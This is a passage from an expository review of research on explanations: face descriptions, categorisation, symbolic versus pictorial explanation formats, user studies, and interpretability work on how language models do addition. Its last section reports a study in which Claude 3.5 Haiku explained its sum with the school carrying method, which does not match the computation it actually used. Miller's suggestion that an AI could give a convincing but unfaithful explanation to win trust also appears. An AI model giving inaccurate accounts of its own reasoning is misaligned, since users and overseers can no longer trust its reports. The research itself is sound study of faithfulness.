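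Ben Newell, John Dunn and Michael Kalish also questioned the experiments themselves. They ran three modified versions of the memory-task experiment and found no sign of two systems. When they reanalysed the 2006 data using only people who had learned the categories and done the memory task properly, the evidence for two systems disappeared. They reproduced the effect of delayed feedback, but it went away when the pattern on the screen during the wait looked less like the material people were learning. These results weaken the case for COVIS, though the theory's supporters have other evidence.

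Animal experiments complicate the "verbal" part of the theory. David Smith and colleagues found that macaques, like people, learn one-dimensional categories faster than ones that combine two dimensions, while pigeons learn both equally fast. The human advantage on rule-based tasks therefore may not come from language, even if language lets people report the rule afterwards.

The number of learning systems matters less for explanation than it might seem, because whether a short sentence can state a category's boundary depends on the boundary and the available words. Even if people learn both kinds of category in the same way, they can exactly describe only the kind whose boundary fits in a short sentence.

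### When a description helps

Describing a face can improve memory for it, particularly when people describe it immediately and are tested later. Weatherford, Carlson and colleagues (2026), in *Different types of facial description alter the confidence–accuracy relationship*, showed students two sets of faces. After each face disappeared, the students either described it or spent 30 seconds doing arithmetic or counting backwards. Some described features, such as the eyes and nose, and others described traits, such as honesty and attractiveness.

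Students who had described one of the sets scored about 0.74 on a recognition test, where zero means they could not tell studied faces from new ones. Those who had described neither set scored 0.41. Describing features helped about as much as describing traits, so going through a face feature by feature doesn't always damage memory.

Students who listed more features for a face were slightly more confident about recognising it (a correlation of 0.12), but no better at remembering which set it came from. Longer lists of traits went with better memory for the set (correlations of 0.66 and 0.64 in two tests), but not with higher confidence. A comment such as "runs a pizza shop" may help someone remember a man's face even if it is completely wrong about him.

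These correlations are weaker evidence than the overall benefit of describing. The students chose how much to write, so those who wrote more about traits may have been paying more attention. The researchers also collected the data in 2012 and 2013 without registering their predictions in advance.

A description can also help someone who has never seen the face. In another experiment, Tyler and colleagues gave people written descriptions and asked them to pick the right face from four similar ones. They were right 62% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. The researchers then gave new participants the best and worst descriptions of each face. These participants were right 91% of the time with the best descriptions and 43% with the worst. "Super-recognisers", who are exceptionally good at identifying faces, wrote somewhat better descriptions than others, but the researchers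 found no obvious difference in the features the two groups mentioned.

How much a description conveys depends partly on what the thing described must be distinguished from. Words work well for a difference that has a name, such as blue eyes among brown-eyed people or a long line among short ones, but poorly for differences within a single label, such as two kinds of drooping eyes, and for combinations of dimensions that have no common unit. In a fair police lineup, everyone matches the witness's description, so the description cannot single out the culprit. John Wixted and Laura Mickes argue that this similarity helps witnesses choose correctly, because they can disregard shared features and notice one that differs, even if they never mentioned it.

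## Why people who ask for explanations want them in symbols

People who ask a doctor or a bank to explain a decision usually expect an answer in words, even though words can leave out a lot, as when a witness describes a face. Researchers have suggested several reasons for this, and experiments support some of them. But most of these experiments compare one verbal explanation with another, so they can't show why people want words at all.

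### The effort of exchanging recordings

Kambhampati and colleagues consider how a person and an AI system could communicate without shared symbols. The person could learn to read the system's internal vectors, which they think would be a poor way for people to design their own future. Otherwise, the two would have to exchange raw data such as images, videos and records of movement, which they call "space time signal tubes". They argue that relying on these alone would put an "intolerably high cognitive load" on people, and suggest that this may be why humans evolved symbolic language.

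They also point out that people invent terms even for skills that are mostly tacit. Their example is the "pick and roll" in basketball (misprinted in the paper as "pitch and roll"), in which a player blocks a teammate's defender and then runs towards the basket to receive a pass. Ten seconds of uncompressed high-definition video of this move, at 30 frames a second and three bytes per pixel, takes up

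1,920 × 1,080 × 3 × 30 × 10 ≈ 1.87 billion bytes

The phrase "pick and roll" takes up 13 bytes, about 140 million times less.

This comparison is unfair because the phrase can be this short only if the listener already knows the concept. Someone who has never watched basketball learns nothing from it. The phrase also leaves out most of the video, such as which way the defender turned. Bytes are a poor measure of effort too, since a fan can easily watch the clip in ten seconds. The real saving comes after the listener has learned the concept, when they can reuse the phrase in every conversation.

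Kambhampati and colleagues argue for the high load but don't report an experiment that measures it. They accept that people could in theory teach a system any preference by comparing recordings, but they think this is very cumbersome when people could just state what they want. For example, someone who wants a delivery robot never to cross a lawn can say so in one sentence. If she instead chooses the better of two recordings, the one where the robot avoids the lawn may also be shorter and quieter, and her choice doesn't show which difference mattered. For a tacit preference, such as how smoothly the robot should turn, choosing between recordings may well be easier than finding the words. The argument from effort is therefore plausible, but it favours symbols only for some tasks.

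### Reasons that nobody can point at

Words can refer to general facts and to things that are absent or merely possible, while pointing can only indicate something that is there. For example, a traveller might say that she took the earlier flight because the later one would have landed after her meeting began. She could point to the departure board, but she couldn't point to her reason, which is a late arrival that never happened.

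Explanations often involve symbols because they are usually about causes. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) reviews what philosophers and psychologists have learned about how people explain things to each other. He notes that many theories define a cause by what would have happened without it.

People don't always need words to think about what would have happened. In an experiment Miller describes, Gerstenberg and colleagues showed people two colliding balls and tracked their eye movements while they judged what would have happened without the collision. The participants looked along the path one ball would have taken. An explainer could draw this path as a dotted line, but the listener would have to know the symbolic convention that a dotted line means "this didn't happen".

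Miller also gives an invented dialogue with a program that classifies pictures of arthropods, the group that includes insects and spiders. A user asks why it labelled one picture a spider instead of a beetle, and it answers that the animal has eight legs while beetles have six. When the user asks how it got eight, it highlights the legs in the picture and counts them. It then explains that almost all the eight-legged animals in its training data had the label "spider", and that it did not consider "octopus" because its function is only to classify arthropods. The program can highlight the legs because they are in the picture, but it has to describe its training data and its function because they are not.

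### Why this and not that

According to Miller, people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else, even if they don't mention the alternative. Philosophers call the actual event the *fact* and the alternative the *foil*. If someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door, "because she was hot" explains why she didn't leave it closed, but not why she opened it instead of turning on the air conditioning, since being hot is a reason to do either.

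The foil determines which features are worth mentioning. Miller's program uses a simple table of features, which includes these three animals:

| | Legs | Stinger | Eyes | Compound eyes | Wings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beetle | 6 | no | 2 | yes | 2 |
| Fly | 6 | no | 5 | yes | 2 |
| Spider | 8 | no | 8 | no | 0 |

To explain why an animal is a beetle and not a spider, the program only needs to give its number of legs. To explain why it is a beetle and not a fly, the program has to give the number of eyes, which is the only feature that differs. In both cases, the user gets one feature instead of five. Miller reports that people rarely expect a complete list of causes, which for a physical event could go back to the Big Bang.

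Selection may favour symbols, because a list of named features is already divided into parts and the explainer can pick one. Pointing also selects, but it picks out a place rather than a property, as a saliency map does. Pointing at the beetle's head can't show that a fly would have had five eyes. However, this link between selection and symbols is an inference, and Miller says that explanations don't have to be in natural language.

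Not everyone agrees that all explanations are contrastive. The philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber, whom Miller discusses, think people ask some questions out of plain curiosity and want the whole chain of causes. *The Preference for Joint Attributions Over Contrast-Factor Attributions in Causal Contrast Situations* reports that even when people compared two cases, they preferred an explanation with several jointly sufficient causes to one that gave only the factor that differed.

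### One disease or two

In *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, Lombrozo (2007) tested whether people prefer explanations with fewer causes. Students imagined being a doctor treating an alien with sore minttels and purple spots. Tritchet's syndrome causes both symptoms. Morad's disease causes only the sore minttels, and a Humel infection causes only the spots. When Lombrozo asked for the most satisfying explanation, 96% chose Tritchet's syndrome.

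That could be simple good sense, because one disease is more likely than two if all three are about equally rare. In a second experiment, Lombrozo therefore told 144 students how many of the planet's 750 aliens had each disease. In one version, 50 had the disease that causes both symptoms, while 268 and 280 had the other two. If the diseases are independent, the probabilities are:

- The single disease: 50/750 ≈ 0.067
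- Both of the others: 268/750 × 280/750 ≈ 0.133

The two-disease explanation was twice as likely as the single-disease one. In the most extreme of the eight versions it was ten times as likely, but over a third of the students still chose the single disease. Across all versions, 71% of students chose the single disease.

Fewer students chose the single disease as it became less likely, so they did take the numbers into account. Lombrozo calculated that, as a group, they behaved as if the simpler explanation started with an advantage of about 4 to 1 (95% interval 2.3 to 6). In the version above, this turns odds of 2 to 1 against the single disease into odds of 2 to 1 in its favour. Poor arithmetic doesn't seem to explain the preference. On a separate problem that required the same kind of calculation, 69% got the right answer, and those who did were not significantly more likely than the others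 to choose two diseases. But when a later experiment left no doubt that the complex explanation was more probable, people could overcome their preference for the simpler one.

The preference for simple explanations also depends on how the causes are arranged. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, a study of 544 adults, found that the preference was strong when the causes had to explain two independent effects, modest when two causes jointly produced a single effect, and reversed in a third arrangement. *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust* cites experiments in natural settings in which people found more complex explanations more satisfying.

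Konuk, Quillien and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Plural Causes*, distinguish working out which explanation is true, as Lombrozo's students had to, from choosing which of the known causes to mention. They described a game in which a player draws one ball from each of three urns and wins if at least two are coloured. The chances of drawing a coloured ball from the urns were 5%, 50% and 95%, and all three balls drawn were coloured. They asked how far each draw, and each pair of draws, explained the win, and both ratings depended on how likely the draws had been.

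Participants also rated the 50% and 95% urns together as a better explanation than the 5% and 50% urns together, although their ratings of the 5% and 95% urns alone didn't differ significantly. So people seem to judge a combination of causes as a unit rather than by adding up its parts. Symbols make these combinations easy to express, because a word like "and" can join any two causes.

The students Lombrozo tested all chose between sentences, so her results can't show whether they would have preferred a picture. They do suggest that being symbolic is not enough to make an explanation appealing. The list of 17 rules that MYCIN printed for one question was entirely symbolic, but few people would call it simple.

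### Reasons that can be checked

Suppose a bank tells an applicant that it refused her loan because her income is below £30,000. She can send a payslip to show that the figure is wrong, or object that the limit is unfair to part-time workers. Because the stated limit also applies to other customers, an auditor can check the explanation by looking for approved loans to customers with incomes below the limit. A regulator can ban the limit or make every bank adopt it. If the bank had only returned her form with the income box highlighted, she would know that her income mattered but not what she would have to disprove.

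Such a reason may still be false, as it was for the applicant whose postcode had actually lowered her score. A reason stated in words is easier to test, but testing it requires access to the bank's records or model.

Miller suggests that if an AI system's goal is to gain a person's trust, a less likely explanation that the person finds more convincing may sometimes be better. Such an explanation would be plausible but not faithful.

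### From machinery to interface

Sun (2026), in *The Changing Role of Symbolic Methods in Artificial Intelligence*, an essay from July 2026, predicts that AI systems will rely less on symbols internally while people rely on them more to understand and control those systems. The argument has four steps:

1. Every computer model of the world is a simplification.
2. Early computers could handle only very simple models, so programs needed explicit symbolic reasoning to make up for what the models left out.
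3. Today's networks learn much richer models from data and need less of this reasoning.
4. Human memory and attention have hardly changed, so people still need simplified symbols.

Sun illustrates this with a traffic light, which reduces a complicated junction to three colours because a driver can't predict the path of every vehicle. Self-driving cars that constantly exchange information might not need the light, but pedestrians still would, and a city regulator can't write laws about the vectors inside the cars. Sun likewise expects people to keep using specifications, safety rules and explanations because they can inspect, debate, revise and enforce them.

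The essay reports no experiments, and its third step is open to doubt. McCoy and colleagues found approximate symbolic structure inside language models, so symbols may still be part of how these models work, even if nobody built them in. Kambhampati and colleagues' case for a symbolic interface is less open to this objection because it assumes nothing about how the system reasons internally.

Sun also argues that an explanation can leave out much of the underlying computation as long as it helps people understand, predict and trust the system. This is reasonable, since a pedestrian doesn't need the cars' calculations. But the light protects her only if the cars stop when it signals her to cross. Similarly, the bank's letter can leave out most of the calculation, but it has to include the postcode.

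### Explaining things to oneself

In *The Roles of Symbols in Neural-based AI*, Silver and Mitchell (2023) propose that symbols help people think as well as communicate with others. In their view, thinking consists of sub-symbolic activity in the brain, and people use symbols to communicate with themselves, describing and guiding this activity, even though they developed symbols mainly to communicate with others. If they are right, an explanation in words also gives the listener symbols to use in their own reasoning.

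Silver and Mitchell give the example of adding three marbles to two. A person can imagine the two groups merging or remember that 2 + 3 = 5, and each method can check the other. Nobody can picture 1,539 × 20 marbles accurately, so that problem has to be solved with symbols. They also speculate that symbols save the brain energy. Sixteen binary digits can give each of 50,000 words its own code, while a full representation of a peach includes its taste, feel and appearance.

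They support part of the hypothesis with an experiment on neural networks that did arithmetic with pictures of handwritten digits. Networks that also had to identify each digit as they read it calculated more accurately. These networks used one of two codes for the digits. One code had a single 1, whose position identified the digit. The other had as many 1s as the digit's value, so five was 000011111. The second code gave better results, even for combinations that weren't in the training data. Labelling the intermediate steps therefore helped, but the better labels showed the quantities they stood for, unlike the word "five". The experiment also involved only artificial networks, so it is weak evidence about people.

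The evidence from people is mixed. Russo and colleagues found that thinking aloud improved students' choices between gambles but made the students worse at mental addition. Miller cites Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo, who found that trying to explain something can improve a person's understanding even when the explanation is wrong.

Silver and Mitchell also suggest that people explain a decision by replaying the sub-symbolic steps that led to it, but this can't always be right. In the choice-blindness experiments, people gave fluent reasons for choosing a face they had rejected, so they had no such steps to replay.

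### When pointing works better

Silver and Mitchell also give an example in which symbols fail. They ask the reader to imagine the taste of peanut butter on a peach, and write that people can almost taste it but can't put it into words. A friend would learn more about the taste by trying a slice than by hearing a description.

Showing or pointing to a thing has an advantage over describing it when the thing is present, both people can perceive it, and the listener mainly needs to know which one it is or where it is. A radiologist who puts a finger on a faint shadow shows a colleague its position and outline at once, while a verbal description would need several measurements. In a study by Tyler and colleagues, students were better at telling different people apart when they could see both photographs than when they had to compare them by talking. This is evidence that seeing can work better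 than describing, although nobody in the study was explaining a judgement.

Pointing also helps when the listener doesn't know the right words. A mechanic can explain a bill by holding up a worn brake pad next to a new one, even if the customer has never heard of brake pads. The customer can see that the worn pad is much thinner, but the mechanic still has to tell her that it came from her car and would soon have failed.

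## Which explanation formats people prefer, and which help them

A loan officer whose computer explains each recommendation may like the explanations, make better decisions with them, or get better at noticing when the computer is wrong, but none of these guarantees the others. If the explanation cites an applicant's low income, the officer may find that reason sensible and never discover that the postcode lowered the score. Studies of explanation formats measure different effects, so a format can do well in one study and badly in another without the results contradicting each other.

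### Simplifying a logical explanation

MYCIN answered one question with a list of 17 rules. Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026), in *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*, tested two ways of simplifying explanations that come from rules. They used answer set programming, in which a programmer writes rules and a solver works out which conclusions fit them. One of their examples decides whether a flower has a scent:

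```
needsWater ← habitatWater
needsWater ← habitatMud
scent      ← spiky, needsWater, headLargerLeaf
```

The arrow means "if" and the commas mean "and". A flower has a scent if it has spiky leaves, needs water, and has a head larger than its leaves.

Suppose the program only has to deal with three flowers, all with spiky leaves. The first lives in water and has a large head, the second lives in mud and has a small head, and the third lives in sand and has a large head. Only the first has a scent. The leaves never make a difference, so the researchers delete that condition, which they call *removal*. Water and mud both lead to "needs water", so they merge the two habitats, which they call *clustering*. The program becomes:

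```
needsWater ← habitatWaterOrMud
scent      ← needsWater, headLargerLeaf
```

The full explanation for the first flower mentions its spiky leaves, its large head and its need for water, which follows from living in water. The simplified explanation leaves out the leaves and gives the habitat as "water or mud".

A simplification m is acceptable if this equation holds for every flower in the set:

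m(AS(P ∪ F)) = AS(m(P) ∪ m(F))

P is the program, F is the list of facts about one flower, and AS stands for the conclusions the solver reaches. So simplifying the conclusions must give the same result as running the simplified program on the simplified facts. This may fail for a flower outside the set the researchers considered, so the shorter explanation is faithful only for flowers in that set. For example, a smooth-leaved flower with a large head that lives in water has no scent according to the original program but has one according to the simplified program.

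In the experiment, people recruited online learned to classify flowers, mushrooms and cacti, each described by six attributes. For each kind, they saw two positive examples with explanations, then classified six new cases without explanations. The researchers included the new cases when determining which details were irrelevant, so the simplified rules were always right.

| Explanation | People | Accuracy compared with the full explanation | Answer time compared with the full explanation |
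|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 19 | | |
| Clustered | 19 | higher (p = 0.009) | no significant difference |
| Details removed | 15 | no significant difference | no significant difference |
| Clustered, with details removed | 44 | higher (p = 0.016) | shorter (p = 0.018) |

Clustering improved performance, but the four groups rated the explanations as equally useful. The differences between the groups were just significant for accuracy (F = 2.72, p = 0.049) and clearer for answer time (F = 6.41, p = 0.001). The groups did not differ significantly in confidence (p = 0.19).

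Saribatur and colleagues conclude that clustering improves understanding and removal reduces effort. The second conclusion is stronger than the data support, because removal significantly reduced the time people took only when combined with clustering. The combined group was also faster than the group with clustering alone (p = 0.017), so removal probably contributed, but the group with removal alone, which would have been the direct test, had only 15 people.

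The evidence on accuracy is not strong either. Four groups allow six pairwise comparisons, and strictly correcting for them would require a p-value below about 0.008, which neither accuracy result reaches. Clustered explanations may also have helped by giving people more information. For example, someone who had seen only scented flowers that live in water would learn from "water or mud" that mud counts too. The reported sample sizes also differ slightly. The researchers give a final sample of 99, but the four groups add up to 97, as do the counts of women, men and others. Subtracting the five excluded people from the 103 who finished gives 98.

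People were more confident in their correct answers (80 out of 100 on average) than in their wrong ones (69), so they had some sense of their own mistakes. The experiment couldn't test whether they would notice the system's mistakes, because the system made none. Every group saw a symbolic explanation, so the results can't show whether a picture would have worked better.

### Explanations that make people worse

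In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) found that a correct explanation can reduce people's performance. They disguised noughts and crosses as a game about islands so that participants could not rely on their experience. A player wins by taking all three territories on an island or three territories with the same resource. A program had learned winning strategies as logical rules, which the researchers turned into text and pictures.

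The strategies depend on "pairs". A player has a pair when she holds two of the three territories she needs and the third is free. To win in two moves, she creates two pairs while leaving her opponent with none. The opponent can block only one, so she wins with the other. To win in three moves, she first creates exactly one pair. After her opponent blocks it, she can use the two-move strategy.

All participants practised on nine positions and learned which of two moves was right, but only one group saw explanations. The main comparison involved 58 people recruited online, with 29 in each group:

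| Position | Effect of the explanations |
|---|---|
| Win in one move | no significant benefit |
| Win in two moves | better play (p = 0.028) |
| Win in three moves | worse play (p = 0.005) |

Ai and colleagues propose two conditions for an explanation to help. The first is that applying it must take less effort than solving the problem without it. This would account for the one-move positions, where the rule is just to make the winning move.

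The second limit concerns how many possible rules a learner would have to search through to find the right one. They estimate this number as

mⁿ × p^((1+j)n)

where m is the number of templates for building rules, p the number of basic terms, j the largest number of conditions in a rule, and n the number of rules in the strategy. In this game m is 4, p is 2 and j is 2, so the formula reduces to 32ⁿ. Two rules give 1,024 possibilities and four give about a million. Written out in full, the three-move strategy has seven rules, which gives about 34 billion.

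Nobody in the study gave a good description of the three-move strategy. The researchers estimated from participants' written descriptions that the people recruited online could cope with about two rules and a small group of students with about four. But they tested the limit on the same experiment that produced these estimates, so the harm at seven rules does not independently confirm it. They also selected the 58 people from a sample of 90 for their middling scores before training. Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses had found no consistent effect. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022), a follow-up, still presents the limits as a conjecture.

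### Longer rules can be more convincing

If long explanations are harder to use, one might expect people to find short ones more convincing, especially as Lombrozo's students preferred one disease to two. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, tested this with rules for classifying mushrooms. Two of the rules their learning programs produced for poisonous mushrooms were:

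- The mushroom smells foul.
- The mushroom has a white veil, closely spaced gills, no bruises, one ring, and a silky stalk above the ring.

The first rule covers 2,160 poisonous mushrooms in the data and the second covers 2,192. Neither covers any edible ones. The two rules are about equally good at picking out poisonous mushrooms, but the researchers thought longer rules like the second looked more convincing.

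In five experiments, 390 people compared pairs of shorter and longer rules about mushrooms, films, traffic accidents and the quality of life in cities, and judged which rule in each pair was more plausible. Across 2,958 judgements, they showed no general preference for the shorter rules, and they slightly preferred the longer ones on two of the four topics.

This is consistent with Lombrozo's result, because a second disease is something else that must have happened to the patient, while a second condition in a rule may just describe the same mushroom in more detail. Fürnkranz and colleagues connect their result with the conjunction fallacy, people's tendency to judge a detailed statement more probable than one of its parts.

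The content of a rule also affects how plausible people find it. In an earlier study, people found it plausible that a city has a high quality of life if it has hosted the Summer Olympics. They were less convinced by a rule based on the number of records made in the city and the number of companies there, although that rule also worked well on the data.

Fürnkranz and colleagues distinguish between a *plausible* rule, which people are likely to accept, and a *comprehensible* one, which they can apply to new cases with few mistakes. Their experiments measured only plausibility. They chose topics that people could understand but not judge reliably, and told participants that they did not have to check the facts. For comprehensibility, they cite a 2011 study by Huysmans and colleagues, in which people answered questions about larger models less accurately, more slowly and with less confidence.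 A longer rule can therefore be more convincing but harder to use.

This is a risk for anyone who chooses explanations by asking customers which they find more convincing. The bank could add true but irrelevant details to its letter, such as how long the applicant has had her account, and some people might find the letter more persuasive.

### How many concepts people can handle

Some methods explain a network's decision with a list of concepts, such as "striped" or "long beak", and show how much each one counted. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) notes that existing methods use hundreds or thousands of concepts. In the paper's studies with people, explanations with more than 32 concepts were much less useful.

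The upper limit of 32 concepts is far higher than the two to four rules in the island game, but the tasks are very different. Someone checking a list can look at each concept separately, while a player has to remember several rules and apply them in order. Neither number is therefore a general limit on what people can understand. A list of fewer than 32 concepts may well work better.

The number of reasons in an explanation can also affect how much people rely on a system. *Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, 2021) cites a study of decision support for doctors in which explanations with too many factors led people to rely too much on the system, and explanations with too few led them to rely on themselves. So a long list may make people less likely to catch an error, even if they never read all of it.

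### Rules against examples

An explanation can also show similar cases instead of stating a rule. van der Waa and colleagues compared the two with an imaginary system that advised people with type 1 diabetes on their insulin dose. If it advised a lower dose on a cold day, the two explanations might be:

- **Rule:** The temperature is below 10 degrees, so a lower dose is advisable. Above 30 degrees, the advice would have been a normal dose.
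- **Examples:** It is 8 degrees today. Yesterday it was 7 degrees, and a lower dose turned out to be right. Two months ago it was 31 degrees, and a normal dose was right.

The first experiment tested how well 45 people understood the system. In the second, 45 other people had to choose the dose themselves. The system's advice was right only two-thirds of the time, and participants could learn from feedback on 18 practice cases when it was wrong. In each experiment, one group saw rules, one saw examples and one saw no explanations.

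| Measure | Rules compared with no explanation | Examples compared with no explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling of understanding the system | higher | no significant difference |
| Naming the factor that decided the advice | better | no significant difference |
| Predicting the advice in new situations | no significant difference | no significant difference |
| Choosing the right dose | no significant difference | no significant difference |
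| Following the system's advice | more often | more often |

People who saw rules felt they understood the system better and were better at naming the deciding factor. But they couldn't predict the system's advice any better than people who saw no explanation. Across all participants, the feeling of understanding had practically no correlation with predicting the advice correctly (r = −0.007) and only a weak, non-significant one with naming the factor (r = 0.19). A designer who only asked people whether they understood would have chosen the rules and overestimated how much they helped.

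The second experiment is the best evidence here on whether explanations help people notice errors, and the result is discouraging. Both kinds of explanation made people follow the advice more often. The researchers write that this happened even when the advice was wrong, although they did not count right and wrong advice separately. Their other results support this reading, because if people had followed only more of the right advice, their choices would have improved by as much as their use of advice increased. Instead, the improvement was small and not significant.

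The groups were small, with about 15 people each, and the result for rules is fragile. The difference between rules and no explanation was barely significant (p = 0.049), and only after the researchers excluded one person who followed the advice just a third of the time. The participants were also healthy people who imagined having diabetes. Many of the situations may have been too easy, since people given no explanation named the deciding factor nearly 70% of the time, compared with 33% expected from guessing.

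Several participants said the explanations didn't include a reason why temperature or another factor should change the dose. MYCIN's rule against giving tetracycline to children didn't include a reason either.

Other comparisons don't produce a consistent winner. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, lists one in which people trusted rules more than examples when they made decisions, but trusted examples more in a simplified substitute task. Both formats helped people and the system perform better together, with no significant difference between them. People may also prefer one format for how a system works and another for its explanations. Studies that van der Waa and colleagues cite found that people preferred a spam filter that worked from examples, but wanted rules to explain a spam filter's decisions.

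Researchers have also compared rules with *weights*, which show how much each feature counted, like the weights people reported for their choices between homes. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) reviews this research and describes the results as mixed. Anchors, a method that produces rules, helped people predict a system more precisely and with less effort in some tasks. Broader studies found that LIME, which produces weights, made a system easier to predict than rule-based alternatives did. A large comparison favoured decision trees, which are also rules, over a model based on weights. These results suggest that the best format depends on the task. They provide little evidence about a preference for symbols, since rules and weights both refer to named features.

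### Explaining a bird to a birdwatcher

To include pictures in the comparison, Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2022), in *Help Me Help the AI*, interviewed 20 users of Merlin, a phone app that identifies birds from photographs and sound recordings. They showed each person one correct identification and two mistakes, with four kinds of explanation:

- **Heat map:** a saliency map with the important regions of the photograph in red.
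- **Examples:** similar photographs of the species that Merlin had named.
- **Concepts:** a list of features in words, such as "long beak", with numbers for how much each counted.
- **Prototypes:** boxes around parts of the bird, each matched with a similar part in another photograph.

The researchers had no access to Merlin's model, so they made up the explanations. The study is therefore informative about what people like, but it can't show which explanations are faithful or improve performance.

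Fourteen of the 20 participants chose prototypes as a favourite. They liked that the explanation divided the bird into parts, as birdwatchers do when they teach one another. They liked concepts for the same reason, but some found the numbers confusing or overwhelming, and one asked whether 1.7 was good. Others thought phrases such as "white body" were too general and wanted birdwatchers' terms, such as "wingbar".

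Opinions on heat maps were the most divided. Many people complained that the maps just highlighted the whole bird, and one asked why the highlighted region was important. Examples were easy to understand, but many people found them uninformative because they didn't show which features mattered. *EUCA* (2021), a framework for designing explanations for ordinary users, lists the same drawback. *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (2023) argues that examples suit people because people form concepts from examples. People may learn that way, but someone who wants to know why an app chose one wren over another still has to find the relevant difference.

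People in this study may have cared more about getting a few specific features than about whether these came as words or pictures. Their favourite format, prototypes, consists mostly of pointing explanations, and one participant liked that they avoided "the whole language issue". But like symbolic explanations, prototypes divide the bird into separate parts that a birdwatcher can compare one by one. With heat maps and examples, viewers have to do more of this themselves.

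Several participants wanted to combine formats. Kim and colleagues suggest putting boxes on the photograph and letting the user tap one to see the matching part and a short description, such as "white stripes across the folded wing". The description would identify what matters in the boxed area.

Participants also expected explanations to help them catch mistakes. If the app listed red feathers on a bird that had none, they could reject the identification. In one example, Merlin had mistaken a marsh wren for a house wren, and a participant noticed that the heat map did not highlight the areas that distinguish the two species, such as the marsh wren's white eyebrow. But that participant and another worried that explanations would make people more likely to believe a wrong identification, as the insulin experiment suggests. The interviews can't show which effect is stronger, because nobody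 had to decide whether to accept an identification.

### Symbols against pictures

None of these studies directly tests whether people generally prefer symbolic explanations. Saribatur and colleagues and Fürnkranz and colleagues compared symbolic explanations with one another. Ai and colleagues gave each participant text and pictures together. Van der Waa and colleagues compared ways of organising information, which they distinguish from the choice between text and pictures. Kim and colleagues included both words and pictures, but their lists of words came with numbers that some people disliked, so people may have preferred prototypes partly because they came with fewer numbers.

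The survey of user studies lists one study in which people rated text above visual explanations for satisfaction and similar qualities. Comparing text with visuals isn't quite the same as comparing symbolic with sub-symbolic explanations, because a bar chart is visual but uses symbols. Satisfaction ratings also don't show which format people would use more successfully.

A fairer test could use the wrens. One group would read "white eyebrow", another would see a box around the eyebrow next to a picture of the same part of a house wren, and a third would see both. The app would sometimes be wrong. Researchers could ask which explanation people liked, test whether they could identify new wrens without the app, and count how often they rejected its mistakes. The house wren picture is needed because a box alone would not show that the eyebrow's colour mattered, which would give the group with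 words an unfair advantage.

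## When a language model explains its own answer

Anyone can ask a language model how it reached an answer and get back a few clear sentences, but it is much harder to find out whether they describe what the model actually did. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, checked one such explanation by tracing how a model added two numbers.

### Adding 36 and 59

The school method works from right to left. First, 6 + 9 = 15, so a pupil writes 5 and carries the 1. Then 3 + 5 + 1 = 9, which makes 95. The pupil has to add the ones first because adding the tens depends on the carried 1.

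Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a different procedure in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. It used two paths at the same time:

```
rough:  "near 36 plus near 60"          → "sum is near 92"  ┐

├→ 95
exact:  "ends in 6 plus ends in 9"      → "sum ends in 5"   ┘
```

Either path alone leaves several possible answers, but together they leave one. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is 3 away, and the next closest is 85, which is 7 away. The rough path can therefore be off by up to 4 and the model will still get the right answer, without either path having to carry a digit.

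After the model answered 95, the researchers asked it how it got that answer. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. The researchers traced the answer in this conversation too and found the same two paths. The model's explanation is plausible and arithmetically correct, but it doesn't match those paths.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, suggests why a model's explanation of a sum can differ from the method it used. The model may have learned to explain sums by imitating explanations that people had written. It had to learn to do sums "in its head" without that guidance, so it developed its own method. Training rewarded it for humanlike explanations and correct answers, and it could produce both without describing how it did the sum.

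### How the researchers traced the sum

Single units in a network are hard to interpret, so Lindsey and colleagues trained a stand-in for part of the model, with 30 million artificial units called *features*. Only a few features are active at once, and many of them respond to something a person can name. To learn what the arithmetic features respond to, the researchers ran the model on all 10,000 sums from 0 + 0 to 99 + 99 and plotted which sums activated each feature. A feature that responds to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 appears as a regular grid of dots.

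They then calculated how strongly each active feature raised or lowered the others for one prompt. They removed the weak connections and grouped similar features by hand. The resulting diagram, which they call an *attribution graph*, shows the steps from the question to the answer.

The graph describes the stand-in, so the researchers tested its predictions by changing features in Claude itself. In one test, the model had to supply the year for a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Volume 1 appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995, and the feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" was active too. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the model's prediction changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the exact path affects the answer, and that the model also uses it when the sum isn't written out.

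However, the method misses a lot. It doesn't explain the model's attention, the mechanism that moves information from one word to another, but takes it as given. The stand-in also reproduces the model imperfectly, and the researchers can't interpret the difference. They got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they say even these successes capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Anthropic adds that a person needs a few hours to understand one graph, even for a prompt of a few dozen words.

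The researchers have direct evidence that the two paths exist. They have weaker evidence that the model did not also carry a 1, because a carrying step could be in the part of the calculation that their method doesn't capture.

### Sums on circles

In 2025 Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark reported that GPT-J, an older open model, represents numbers using circles combined with a straight line that tracks the size of the number. A point that goes round a circle while moving along a line traces a helix, like a spring.

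A circle makes it easy to add last digits. On a circle with ten positions, each step is 36 degrees, so 6 is at 216 degrees and 9 is at 324 degrees. Adding the angles gives 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180 degrees, the position of 5. The school method would carry the full turn as a 1, but a position on the circle doesn't record it.

Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes a mechanism of this kind in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of neural networks, found that layer 18 of the model adds numbers on several circles at once. For 36 + 59 the circles would give:

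| Positions on the circle | 36 | 59 | Sum |
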